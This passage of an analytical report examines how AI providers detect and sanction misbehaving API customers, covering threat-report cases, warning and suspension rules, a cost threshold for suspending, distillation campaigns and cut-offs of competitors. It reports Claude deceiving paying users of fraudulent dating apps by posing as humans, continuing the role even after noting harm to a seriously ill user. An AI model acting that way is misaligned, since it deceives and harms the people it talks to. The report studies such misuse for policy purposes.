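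OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) includes a case the company named "Peer Review". People apparently in China used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool that looked for human rights protests and was meant to pass its findings to the Chinese authorities. Hussain's *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) recounts that they also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and analyse screenshots announcing Uyghur protests.

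These people were using a chatbot to work on their tool, but the tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI could cut off their help with debugging, but it couldn't switch off the tool.

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America, which ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of influence, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted.

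That rating measures how far the operation spread, and ChatGPT's part in it was smaller than the rating might suggest. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to produce campaign material.

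### Offenders with a product

The dating network is the clearest recent case of an integrator that was itself the offender. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people. Users paid to keep chatting. To reassure increasingly suspicious customers, the studio hired real people for video calls, about one for every three AI characters. It got much of its access through resellers, and Anthropic had to ban many throwaway accounts as well as those the studio's employees held directly.

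Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary roleplay app, and no single conversation showed that customers were paying for what they thought was a human. In a few cases, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued the role.

A smaller case, which OpenAI called "Date Bait", involved one API customer and a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in Cambodia. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models posed as the flirtatious receptionist of an escort service and directed Indonesian men to Telegram. There, human scammers used ChatGPT to help press the men to pay for a series of "tasks". They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking staff, to write daily reports on each victim and, in some cases, to get tax advice, giving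 their occupation as "scammer".

The API traffic in such cases may look like harmless flirting, while the same people's other accounts reveal the business behind it. The virus researchers' platform was exposed in a similar way. A provider that suspects an integrator should therefore look for its staff's chatbot and coding accounts, subject to the provider's privacy rules. This won't help if the staff use another company's tools.

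Criminals also sell AI products to each other. One product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a custom-made AI for writing malware and phishing messages. It was a combination of commercial and open-source tools, according to the security news site Security Affairs, citing Google's February 2026 threat report. A provider whose model is used in such a product can cut off access to it, but the seller can switch to another model.

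### How often the offender has a product

Anthropic's September report covers 44 cases, counting each company and group separately. They can be sorted by whether the offender ran something that passed other people's requests to Claude.

| How the offender used Claude | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran an app, AI service or intermediary that passed other people's requests to Claude | 6 |
| Used Claude to build or supply a service for paying clients | 3 |
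| Collected Claude's answers to train or test its own models, without passing on customers' live requests | 4 |
| Used Claude for its own operations, or stole other customers' access | 31 |

The six in the first row are the dating studio, two intermediaries that served scientists, and three Chinese AI companies. The three in the second row are harder to classify. They are the French advertising agency, whose readers saw articles Claude had written but never sent Claude a request; a Turkish company that sold an election-manipulation platform; and a surveillance company whose system was still at the pilot stage.

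By this count, 14% of the cases clearly involved a product or an intermediary, or 20% including the borderline ones. The proportion is similar in OpenAI's February 2026 report, where only one of the seven cases, "Date Bait", involved an API customer. Most of the other offenders in the two reports were people using a chatbot or a coding tool, or running their own scripts.

Threat reports are a poor guide to how often integrators break the rules, because the teams that write them look for spies, propagandists and criminals. A tutoring company that forgets to check its users' ages is violating its contract, but it isn't a threat actor. Neither FoloToy nor Delphi would fit easily into a threat report. Someone who polices integrators will find useful investigative methods in these reports, but few examples of the violations they are likely to see most often.

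### Threat reports as evidence

Providers choose unusual cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found. They are a tiny selection, since Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Reports include only cases the provider caught, so even a complete set couldn't show what share of offenders it misses.

Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified their methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. A sample this large gives a better picture of how attackers use Claude than a few memorable cases do. But Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to assess, so the sample probably overrepresents attackers who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them.

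Most case descriptions in the reports omit how long detection took, though other dates in the text sometimes allow a minimum estimate. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations that it disrupted from December onwards. The network therefore kept its access for at least eleven weeks after 11 September, and it published at least 8,913 articles in all. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the sites had not yet attracted a real audience. That may be true, but audience size doesn't measure how quickly Anthropic noticed the network.

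Providers also depend on what offenders tell the model. The "Date Bait" scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI warned that it couldn't verify this. Scam workers may exaggerate to impress their managers, and propagandists may do the same when they report their successes to a superior.

Threat reports also serve the companies' own interests. They advertise the provider's vigilance, and stories about dangerous people misusing a powerful model advertise the model too. In several of its cases, Anthropic accuses its Chinese competitors. Admissions that embarrass a provider are easier to believe because they go against its interests. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude helped one Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions without any safeguard intervening, and that the operator of the virus researchers'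 platform returned within days of the ban.

Some findings have outside support. Anthropic's description of the surveillance company matched a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, and Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on a hotel Wi-Fi attack that appears among Anthropic's espionage cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, so Google can compare what it sees in Gemini with evidence from victims' networks and depend less on the offender's own account.

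Publishing a case also lets others investigate it further and find evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's logs. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* says that OpenAI started with some AI-generated social media posts and found a website of copied and misattributed academic work behind them. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) then reported that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

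Researchers use the reports to make their tests more realistic. Hussain cited "Peer Review" as one of the real surveillance operations behind a set of 110 test prompts for ChatGPT. Security teams can search their own systems for the published indicators. Verizon's annual data breach report included some of Anthropic's results on the 832 accounts. The reports can serve these purposes even if the published cases aren't typical, since a company can block a scammer's domain without knowing how many other scammers the provider missed.

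## Choosing between a warning, a partial block and a full cut-off

After an investigation, and sometimes before it ends, the provider has to decide how much of the customer's access to remove. Cutting off the whole organisation is the bluntest choice, but several milder sanctions leave the product running.

| Sanction | What stops working | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer | Nothing, if an extra check finds no problem | The person waiting |
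| Refused or altered answer | One answer | The person who asked |
| Warning | Nothing yet | The integrator |
| Usage limit | Requests above the limit | Any end user, at busy times |
| Block on one end user | That person's requests | That person |
| Loss of one model | Features that need the model | All end users, unless the integrator can switch models |
| Suspension of the organisation | All requests, for a time | All end users |
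| Termination | All requests, for good | All end users |

Some of these measures are harsher than they look. A single delay is trivial, but in June 2026 OpenAI said that if an account sent many risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests, it might run extra checks on every request the account sent to two of its GPT-5.6 models, on any subject. Further risky requests could prolong the extra checks. OpenAI sometimes offered to rerun a delayed request on a faster, less capable model that skipped them.

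Even a block on one end user can have lasting effects, because OpenAI can't currently unblock a safety identifier. If OpenAI blocks the wrong student in the homework app, the obvious remedy is for the integrator to give the student a new identifier, but that looks the same as helping a banned user come back.

### OpenAI's seven-day sequence

Suppose someone uses the homework app to ask how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and the app doesn't send safety identifiers. After repeated high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and e-mails the developer a warning. The developer then usually has seven days to stop the requests before the app loses access to GPT-5.

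If the warning goes to an inbox nobody checks, the company behind the app may first learn of the problem when its 20,000 students start seeing errors. It may be able to restore service by switching models, since OpenAI cuts off access to only one at this step. If the app sends user identifiers, OpenAI can instead delay or block only the user involved.

OpenAI offers a chance to correct the problem only for "some policy violations", so integrators can't assume the sequence gives them a week's grace for every violation. For account warnings in general, OpenAI sets the deadline in each notice and may close the account permanently if the customer misses it. It also warns that its criteria may change.

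OpenAI's guide doesn't give the share of warned organisations that fix the problem in time, which would be the best test of the design. The warnings prevent many needless cut-offs if nearly all of these organisations do so, but mainly give offenders another week of access if few do.

### Cybersecurity models

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers API models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access while it reviews what happened. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy".

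The seven-day period here seems to be the length of the suspension, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends". An integrator that confuses it with the seven days in the GPT-5 sequence will expect a week's notice that it may not get.

An integrator can send OpenAI an optional safety identifier for each end user. OpenAI may then suspend only the user concerned, and it says it does so after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. It doesn't mention review or warnings in that case, so the decision may be less carefully considered.

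Customers with zero data retention face the same suspensions, and OpenAI also blocks individual requests from them. The error can arrive in the middle of an answer, so a security firm's report on a software flaw might stop halfway. OpenAI doesn't explain the extra blocks, but it probably has to stop more requests as they arrive because it can't review stored ones later. It admits that it is still calibrating its systems and that they will sometimes flag legitimate security work.

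Suspending access before issuing a warning is easier to defend for computer intrusions than for most other misuse. One group took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a seven-day warning would have come too late.

### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish

Anthropic bases its API warnings on continuing violations across the customer's entire API account, so a company with three products could presumably get a warning because of one. It publishes neither the threshold nor a deadline. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while its members' own accounts stay in good standing.

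Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, also lets the company slow a customer's access and block or modify the model's outputs. ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic could alter an answer without telling the user. Unannounced changes would also cause trouble for an honest integrator, whose developers might spend days looking for a bug in their own code.

Google lists four steps it may take with Gemini API customers. It may e-mail a customer to understand the product, limit the customer's usage, suspend access temporarily and, as a last resort for serious violations, close the customer's access to the API and other Google services. Google doesn't promise to take the steps in order. Google says that project owners on its cloud platform must fix violations immediately. Terms that ConductAtlas recorded in September 2026 allow thirty days to cure a material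 breach before termination, but Google can terminate immediately if it reasonably decides that the breach can't be cured.

Microsoft typically lets customers explain or fix the abuse and take steps to prevent it from recurring, unless it is severe or has happened before. Customers who have opted out of human review can also lose access, and Microsoft may then ask them to turn it back on to reduce the risk of later limits. This sanction is useful because it gives the provider the information it needs to tell a guilty customer from an innocent one.

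The providers broadly agree on which factors should determine the penalty. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and past or repeat violations. Google also distinguishes severe and recurring abuse from other abuse. Microsoft also considers intent, and treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of it. That inference is sound for a customer who writes its own prompts but weaker for an integrator, because the attempts may come from an end user the integrator has never met. The companies don't explain how they weigh these factors, for instance whether one severe violation counts for more than a hundred minor ones.

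### When providers skip the warning

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case for immediate revocation. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it bans any user who tries to generate or upload such material. It also bans developers who themselves break its child safety rules.

If the offender is an integrator's end user, OpenAI notifies the integrator and gives it the chance to ban that user. This notice serves as a warning, which is reasonable when the integrator did nothing wrong and is the one able to remove the user. OpenAI bans the integrator only if it fails to deal with a persistent pattern of offenses.

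The provider may misjudge which situation it faces. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company says that OpenAI closed its account although it used the API only for chat, search and recommendation demos on its website. The company suspects that someone stole a key. Only its side is public, so it is unclear who sent the flagged requests. If a thief sent them, disabling the stolen key would have stopped the thief, and the demos could have kept running on a new key.

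In cases of planned violence, OpenAI promises in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) to revoke access immediately once it decides that someone has committed a bannable offence. That decision takes longer because trained reviewers first read the flagged conversation and its context, since software may not be able to tell a novelist from someone planning an attack. After a ban, OpenAI may close the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. It can do this for ChatGPT users because it holds their accounts, but for an end user of the homework app it may have only a coded identifier to block.

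### Reports to the police

OpenAI does not tell anyone but the user about most bans, including those for violence. It notifies law enforcement when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It first investigates a limited number of cases in more depth using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI keeps the criteria flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the means or the timing.

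If its staff judge that an attack is unlikely, OpenAI can therefore cut off a user without reporting them to the police, even if they asked for help with a bomb. That spares people who were only boasting or fantasising, but the company has to predict violence from text. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of referrals or how many were warranted.

OpenAI reports every instance of child abuse material it finds, including requests for it, whether or not harm is imminent. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement. According to OpenAI, a report may contain the material itself and information about the user and the child. OpenAI sends supplementary reports in the worst cases, such as continuing abuse, so there are more reports than offenders.

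Reporting an integrator's end user is harder, because a safety identifier doesn't name anyone. The integrator may have the user's name and e-mail address, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* tells developers to link every upload to a user. If the integrator hasn't linked them, the police may get little more than the address of the integrator's server.

### A simplified rule for suspending during a review

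Outside these extreme cases, the provider often has to choose before it knows whether the customer has done anything wrong. A simplified rule can show what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability of a real violation, *h* the daily harm if it continues, and *c* the daily harm from cutting off an innocent customer.

If the provider leaves access on during the review, the expected harm is *p* × *h* a day. If it suspends, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c* a day. Suspending is better when *p* × *h* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to:

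*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If a day of misuse would do nine times as much harm as a day of wrongful suspension, as might be true of a suspected break-in, the provider should suspend access when the probability of misuse is above 10%. If it would do only a quarter as much harm, as might be true when a shop's chat window fails to mention that it is an AI, the provider should wait until it is more than 80% sure.

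The invented detector from the discussion of API traffic gives some values for *p*.

| Evidence against the customer | Chance of a real violation | Suspend if daily harm is more than |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 9% | 10.5 times the daily cost of a wrongful cut-off |
| Two flags, when half the false ones recur | 15% | 5.6 times |
| Two flags with independent errors | 90% | 0.11 times |
| One flag and a payment card shared with a banned customer | 96% | 0.04 times |

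The rule also shows why providers need mild sanctions. Suppose a day of misuse does as much harm as a day of wrongful suspension, so the provider should suspend a customer only if the probability of misuse is above 50%. If delaying answers for an extra check would prevent the same misuse but do a thousandth as much harm to an innocent customer, the provider can add the delay when the probability is only about 0.1%.

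The provider has to guess both quantities, and has no common unit for comparing a frightened child with a day's lost sales. The rule also assumes that harm and cost build up evenly, which they may not. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes Google Cloud's wrongful suspension of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Google restored access to the account seven minutes after Railway filed an urgent ticket, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, servers and networking all had to recover separately. A large one-off cost like this raises the threshold for a short suspension. An AI API should recover faster, since the next request works once access is restored, though customers who left during the outage may not return.

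Most of the harm falls on other people, and the integrator absorbs most of the loss from a wrongful suspension, so the provider bears only part of either. A provider that considered only its own interests might suspend a small customer too readily and wait too long to suspend one whose fees it would miss. Publicity quickly changes its calculation, which would fit OpenAI's suspension of the Kumma bear's maker within days of the damaging report.

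### Innocent end users

Even when the integrator is guilty, many of its end users are not, and a full cut-off takes away their service too. Call their combined daily loss *u*, and let *c* now cover only the integrator's own loss. The provider incurs *u* whenever it suspends, whether or not the suspicion is correct, so the threshold becomes:

*p* > (*c* + *u*) / (*c* + *h*)

If the harm is nine times *c*, the threshold is 10% when innocent users lose nothing, 20% when their loss equals *c*, and 60% when it is five times *c*. Once their loss is as large as the harm, suspending the whole organisation isn't worthwhile even with proof, and the provider needs a narrower measure.

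In the homework app, one user sent 58 of the 60 flagged requests. Blocking that user would not affect service for the other 19,999 people, and the two remaining requests would hardly justify suspending everyone.

Sometimes there is little innocent use to protect. Spammers ran AkiraBot, and nobody depended on it for anything useful. When a toy talks to children about sex, cutting off its access takes away the same service that is harming them, so *u* may be close to zero or even negative.

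How much a suspension shuts down also depends on what else the customer runs in the same account. When Google suspends a cloud project, everything in it stops running, including software unrelated to AI. After nine months, Google marks the project for deletion. In *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, a customer complains that Google suspended a project containing a business-critical internal system after someone else used Gemini through it without permission. The customer had already deleted the suspect key. Another customer, in *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, describes losing a live service without warning.

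Both posts give only the customer's side. But if the misuse is confined to an AI model, a provider that also sells servers can usually switch off the model and leave the servers running. It should stop the rest only for a specific reason, such as signs that an intruder controls the whole project.

### Publishing the thresholds

OpenAI publishes how long it usually waits after a warning, but not how many flagged requests trigger one. The published deadline helps an honest integrator decide who should read the warning e-mails and how quickly they must be able to search their logs, but it would also help a dishonest one. The fraudulent dating apps that Anthropic shut down were sending about 170,000 messages a day, so a week's notice would have allowed roughly 1.2 million more.

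If a provider also published the number of flags that triggers a penalty, offenders would know how far they could go. Honest integrators would gain less, because they can't see how the provider's classifiers scored their requests and so couldn't count how many flags they had left.

Integrators are more likely to need details of what went wrong, because they can't do much with a seven-day deadline if they don't know what to fix. After OpenAI warned his organisation, the developer Portocarrero asked for an example of the misuse so that he could prevent it. OpenAI upheld the warning and said it would not consider further requests about the case. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, another developer complains that OpenAI shuts developers off "with no information flow, no dialog".

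Providers could give the integrator the time of one flagged request and any safety identifier attached to it. The integrator could then find the conversation in its own records, if it keeps them, as Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises. A dishonest integrator would learn which of its requests the classifier had caught, so the provider might reasonably withhold these details when it suspects the integrator itself.

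### Whether large customers get more patience

Google has openly treated some customers more patiently than others, though in a case about payment fraud. The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) reported that the company changed its rules after a customer publicly complained about a sudden automated suspension. Google would no longer automatically suspend established customers for suspected fraud if they had a clean record and used offline billing. Those who paid online would get five days to fix a problem, and the rest would get a second human review before suspension.

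For AI misuse, the published differences in how providers treat large customers concern monitoring, such as Google's and Microsoft's exemptions from human review. Less scrutiny probably means fewer sanctions, but neither company says it gives large customers more time to fix a violation, and OpenAI's seven-day sequence has no exception for them.

Google suspended Railway even though the company spends more than $10 million with it, according to *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026). The suspension was part of an automated sweep across many accounts, and Railway says Google didn't contact customers individually beforehand. TechRadar reported that Google was responding to a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users.

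Railway got help quickly after it complained because it could contact its account manager directly. Le (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry*, describes a start-up's experience that same week. Microsoft blocked its AI resource after a small batch of requests. The block had lasted several days when Le, who was unwilling to pay for support, asked for help on a public forum. Three days later, a Microsoft moderator replied that Le would have to submit an appeal. These are two anecdotes about different companies, but they suggest that a large customer's main advantage may be faster access to someone who can undo a mistake.

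By the simplified rule, size alone doesn't justify more patience. A company with ten times as many users may lose ten times as much from a wrongful suspension, and so may its users, but a real violation may also do ten times the harm. Multiplying *c*, *u* and *h* by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. A long clean record is a better reason for patience, because it lowers the probability that the suspicion is correct. A small customer with such a record may therefore deserve more patience than a large one that signed up last week.

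## Cutting off competitors and companies suspected of copying a model

Providers also cut off companies they suspect of copying their models, and some that a rival has bought or is about to buy. In these cases the provider competes with the company it cuts off, so outsiders have more reason to doubt its motives than when it stops a toy from talking to children about sex.

### Why providers forbid copying

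A company distils a model by training its own model on the other's outputs. Besides collecting ordinary answers, it can ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning, which is more useful for training than an answer alone, or to grade the weaker model's attempts.

Providers have a commercial reason to forbid this kind of copying. A provider spends heavily to make a model good at, say, writing software, and a rival can then buy millions of examples of that skill at ordinary API prices. If an average exchange cost ten cents (an invented figure), 16 million exchanges would cost $1.6 million. The rival would still need a decent model to train, but it would skip much of the experimentation and could undercut the provider.

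Anthropic gave the safety reason for preventing copying in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). A copy can acquire the original's abilities without the safeguards that keep people from using them for hacking or biological weapons. The original's provider can't monitor how people use the copy or cut off their access, and nobody can if the copy's maker publishes the weights.

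This is a serious argument for the most capable models, but the contracts forbid much more than dangerous copying. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars customers from using output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A rival that used output this way would break the rule even if its safeguards were excellent, while a company that trained an unsafe model for a purpose OpenAI doesn't serve might not. A rule aimed only at safety would depend on what the new model could do and who could use it.

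The agreement allows for a "Permitted Exception". Earlier OpenAI terms, in a copy held by the government IT reseller Carahsoft, let customers use output to train models meant mainly to categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they kept those models to themselves. On those terms, the homework company could train a small program to sort questions into algebra and geometry, but it couldn't train a general chatbot on OpenAI's answers and sell it. It is less clear whether the company could train a maths tutor that runs only inside its own app, since students also use ChatGPT as a tutor. The company would also have to check OpenAI's service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, which override the agreement wherever the two conflict.

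OpenAI has also sold distillation as a service. In October 2024 it launched a tool for training its smaller models on the output of its larger ones. The resulting models stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor them, charge for their use and switch them off, which addressed both the safety and commercial concerns.

### ByteDance and the fraudulent accounts

An early public case concerned ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2023 The Verge reported, citing internal documents, that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models to help train and evaluate a model of its own. OpenAI suspended the company's account while it investigated, but described ByteDance's use of the API as minimal. ByteDance replied that it had used some output to label data early in the project and had removed it from the training data around mid-2023.

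ByteDance also had a licence from Microsoft to use the same models through Azure, so suspending its OpenAI account would not by itself have ended its access to them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation.

The campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026 were much larger and better hidden. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

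| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | How Anthropic linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading, and answers on political subjects that censors would accept | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and the use of software tools | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
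| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is not unusual for a business customer, so a limit on each account would have missed most of this traffic. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The campaigns were recognizable because coordinated accounts sent variants of the same narrow request tens of thousands of times.

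MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. These counts are only a rough guide to what each company gained, because a model may learn more from 150,000 well-chosen examples of reasoning than from millions of near-duplicates.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that the accounts were for copying Claude, because few ordinary customers rebuild their systems around a new model in a day. It also shows the risk of watching a suspected copier instead of suspending it, since a provider can easily restore a wrongly suspended account but can't take back answers that a rival has already saved.

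Anthropic responded by adding new detectors for this kind of traffic and tightening identity checks on education, security research and start-up accounts. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities. It also began work on making Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

Metadata that points to named employees is strong evidence of who sent the requests, but the evidence of what they did with the answers is weaker. A provider sees a company collecting output and infers that the company trained a model on that output, though a company comparing Claude with its own model might also send many repetitive prompts. Anthropic was accusing competitors, and it didn't publish the underlying logs.

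### The dispute over whether distillation is wrong

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. One US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

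The Chinese reply is right about distillation itself, which wrongs nobody when a company distils its own model, but it doesn't excuse the way these companies are accused of using it. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names to get a service the provider has refused to sell it deceives the provider and breaks a contract, whatever it does with the answers.

A provider might still struggle to win in court. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's outputs, so the provider has little to license and must rely on contract law. They think bans on building competing models are even harder to enforce than rules on responsible use. They observed that providers had suspended accounts over such terms but had not sued for damages or an injunction. If they are right,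 revoking access is nearly the only remedy a provider has, and the provider can use it without proving a case in court.

### Windsurf and OpenAI lose access to Claude

Anthropic has also restricted companies it had not accused of copying. In June 2025 it cut most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had received less than five days' notice and had wanted to keep paying for full capacity. Windsurf had to look for other suppliers and remove Claude from its free plan.

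Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that computing power was scarce and that Anthropic wanted to save it for lasting partners. These were commercial reasons, and he did not claim that Windsurf had broken a rule. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product.

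Around the beginning of August, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools and had violated its terms, which forbid customers to build competing products or train competing models. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared its coding, writing and handling of dangerous requests with those of OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

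Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests, and later that month the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. The exception was sensible, because a ban on all use by competitors would exclude some of the people best able to find a model's faults. But it left the two companies to argue over where evaluation ends and product development begins, since an engineer who learns that Claude handles a certain bug better has done both.

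### OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access

A year later, OpenAI made a similar decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, the maker of the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. One of OpenAI's large customers now belonged to a direct competitor. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had already released a model together, Grok 4.5, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

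On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service". It cited two earlier breaches by companies that now belong to SpaceX. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. For the admission, OpenAI linked to a Forbes report about xAI training models on data distilled from OpenAI's models.

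The xAI breach is directly relevant, since Cursor's traffic would give xAI plenty of answers to copy. The Twitter breach may be much less relevant. Musk announced in December 2022 that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data. If that was the breach, Twitter committed it as OpenAI's supplier, so it is weak evidence of how SpaceX would treat OpenAI's models.

OpenAI praised Cursor's team and didn't accuse the company itself of anything. A clause in their custom agreement gave OpenAI a limited time to end the contract after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it said was the longest the contract allowed. The proposed end date was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, so the clause probably set a 90-day window.

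During that time Cursor would keep the models it already had but would not receive Astra, the model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI said stronger models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them. According to an OpenAI help page, programmers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor after the shutoff, either with their own API keys or through an extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

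Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Musk wrote "I couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reported both replies. It also reported that, within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX at the time.

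On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement for the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, to offer all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams. The deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

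### Telling enforcement from self-interest

A provider can cut off a company both to stop it from copying a model and to hinder a competitor. Outsiders can't read the provider's internal discussions, but they can check which rule it cited, whether it had evidence against that particular customer, how much notice it gave, whether it treated similar customers the same way and, if it restored access, what led it to do so.

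| Customer | Ground the provider gave | Evidence against this customer | Notice | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2023 | Suspected breach of policy | Internal documents in the press | None reported | Suspended during an investigation |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Its expected owner and scarce computing power | None | Less than five days | Returned under a different owner |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Ban on competing products | Staff use of Claude, which OpenAI called evaluation | None reported | Continued for benchmarking and safety tests |
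| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, 2026 | Ban on distillation and on use from China | Linked accounts and traffic patterns | None reported | Anthropic banned accounts, but others replaced them |
| Cursor, 2026 | Doubt about its new owner's future compliance | None, but sister companies had broken contracts | 76 days | Never ended |

The Cursor case looks like a weak example of enforcement, because OpenAI used a right to cancel and named no rule that Cursor had broken. A supplier may reasonably cancel without waiting for a customer to break a rule when the customer's sister company has admitted breaking one. But the supplier is then judging whether the customer is reliable, and the customer has no violation to fix.

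The long notice seems compatible with OpenAI's stated fear of copying. A company with that fear would not normally leave access running for another 76 days, but OpenAI held back Astra, the model most worth copying, and the delay mostly protected programmers who had done nothing wrong. Offering those programmers their own keys also fits the stated reason fairly well, because OpenAI would then have a direct contract with each of them, although its answers would still appear inside software that SpaceX controlled.

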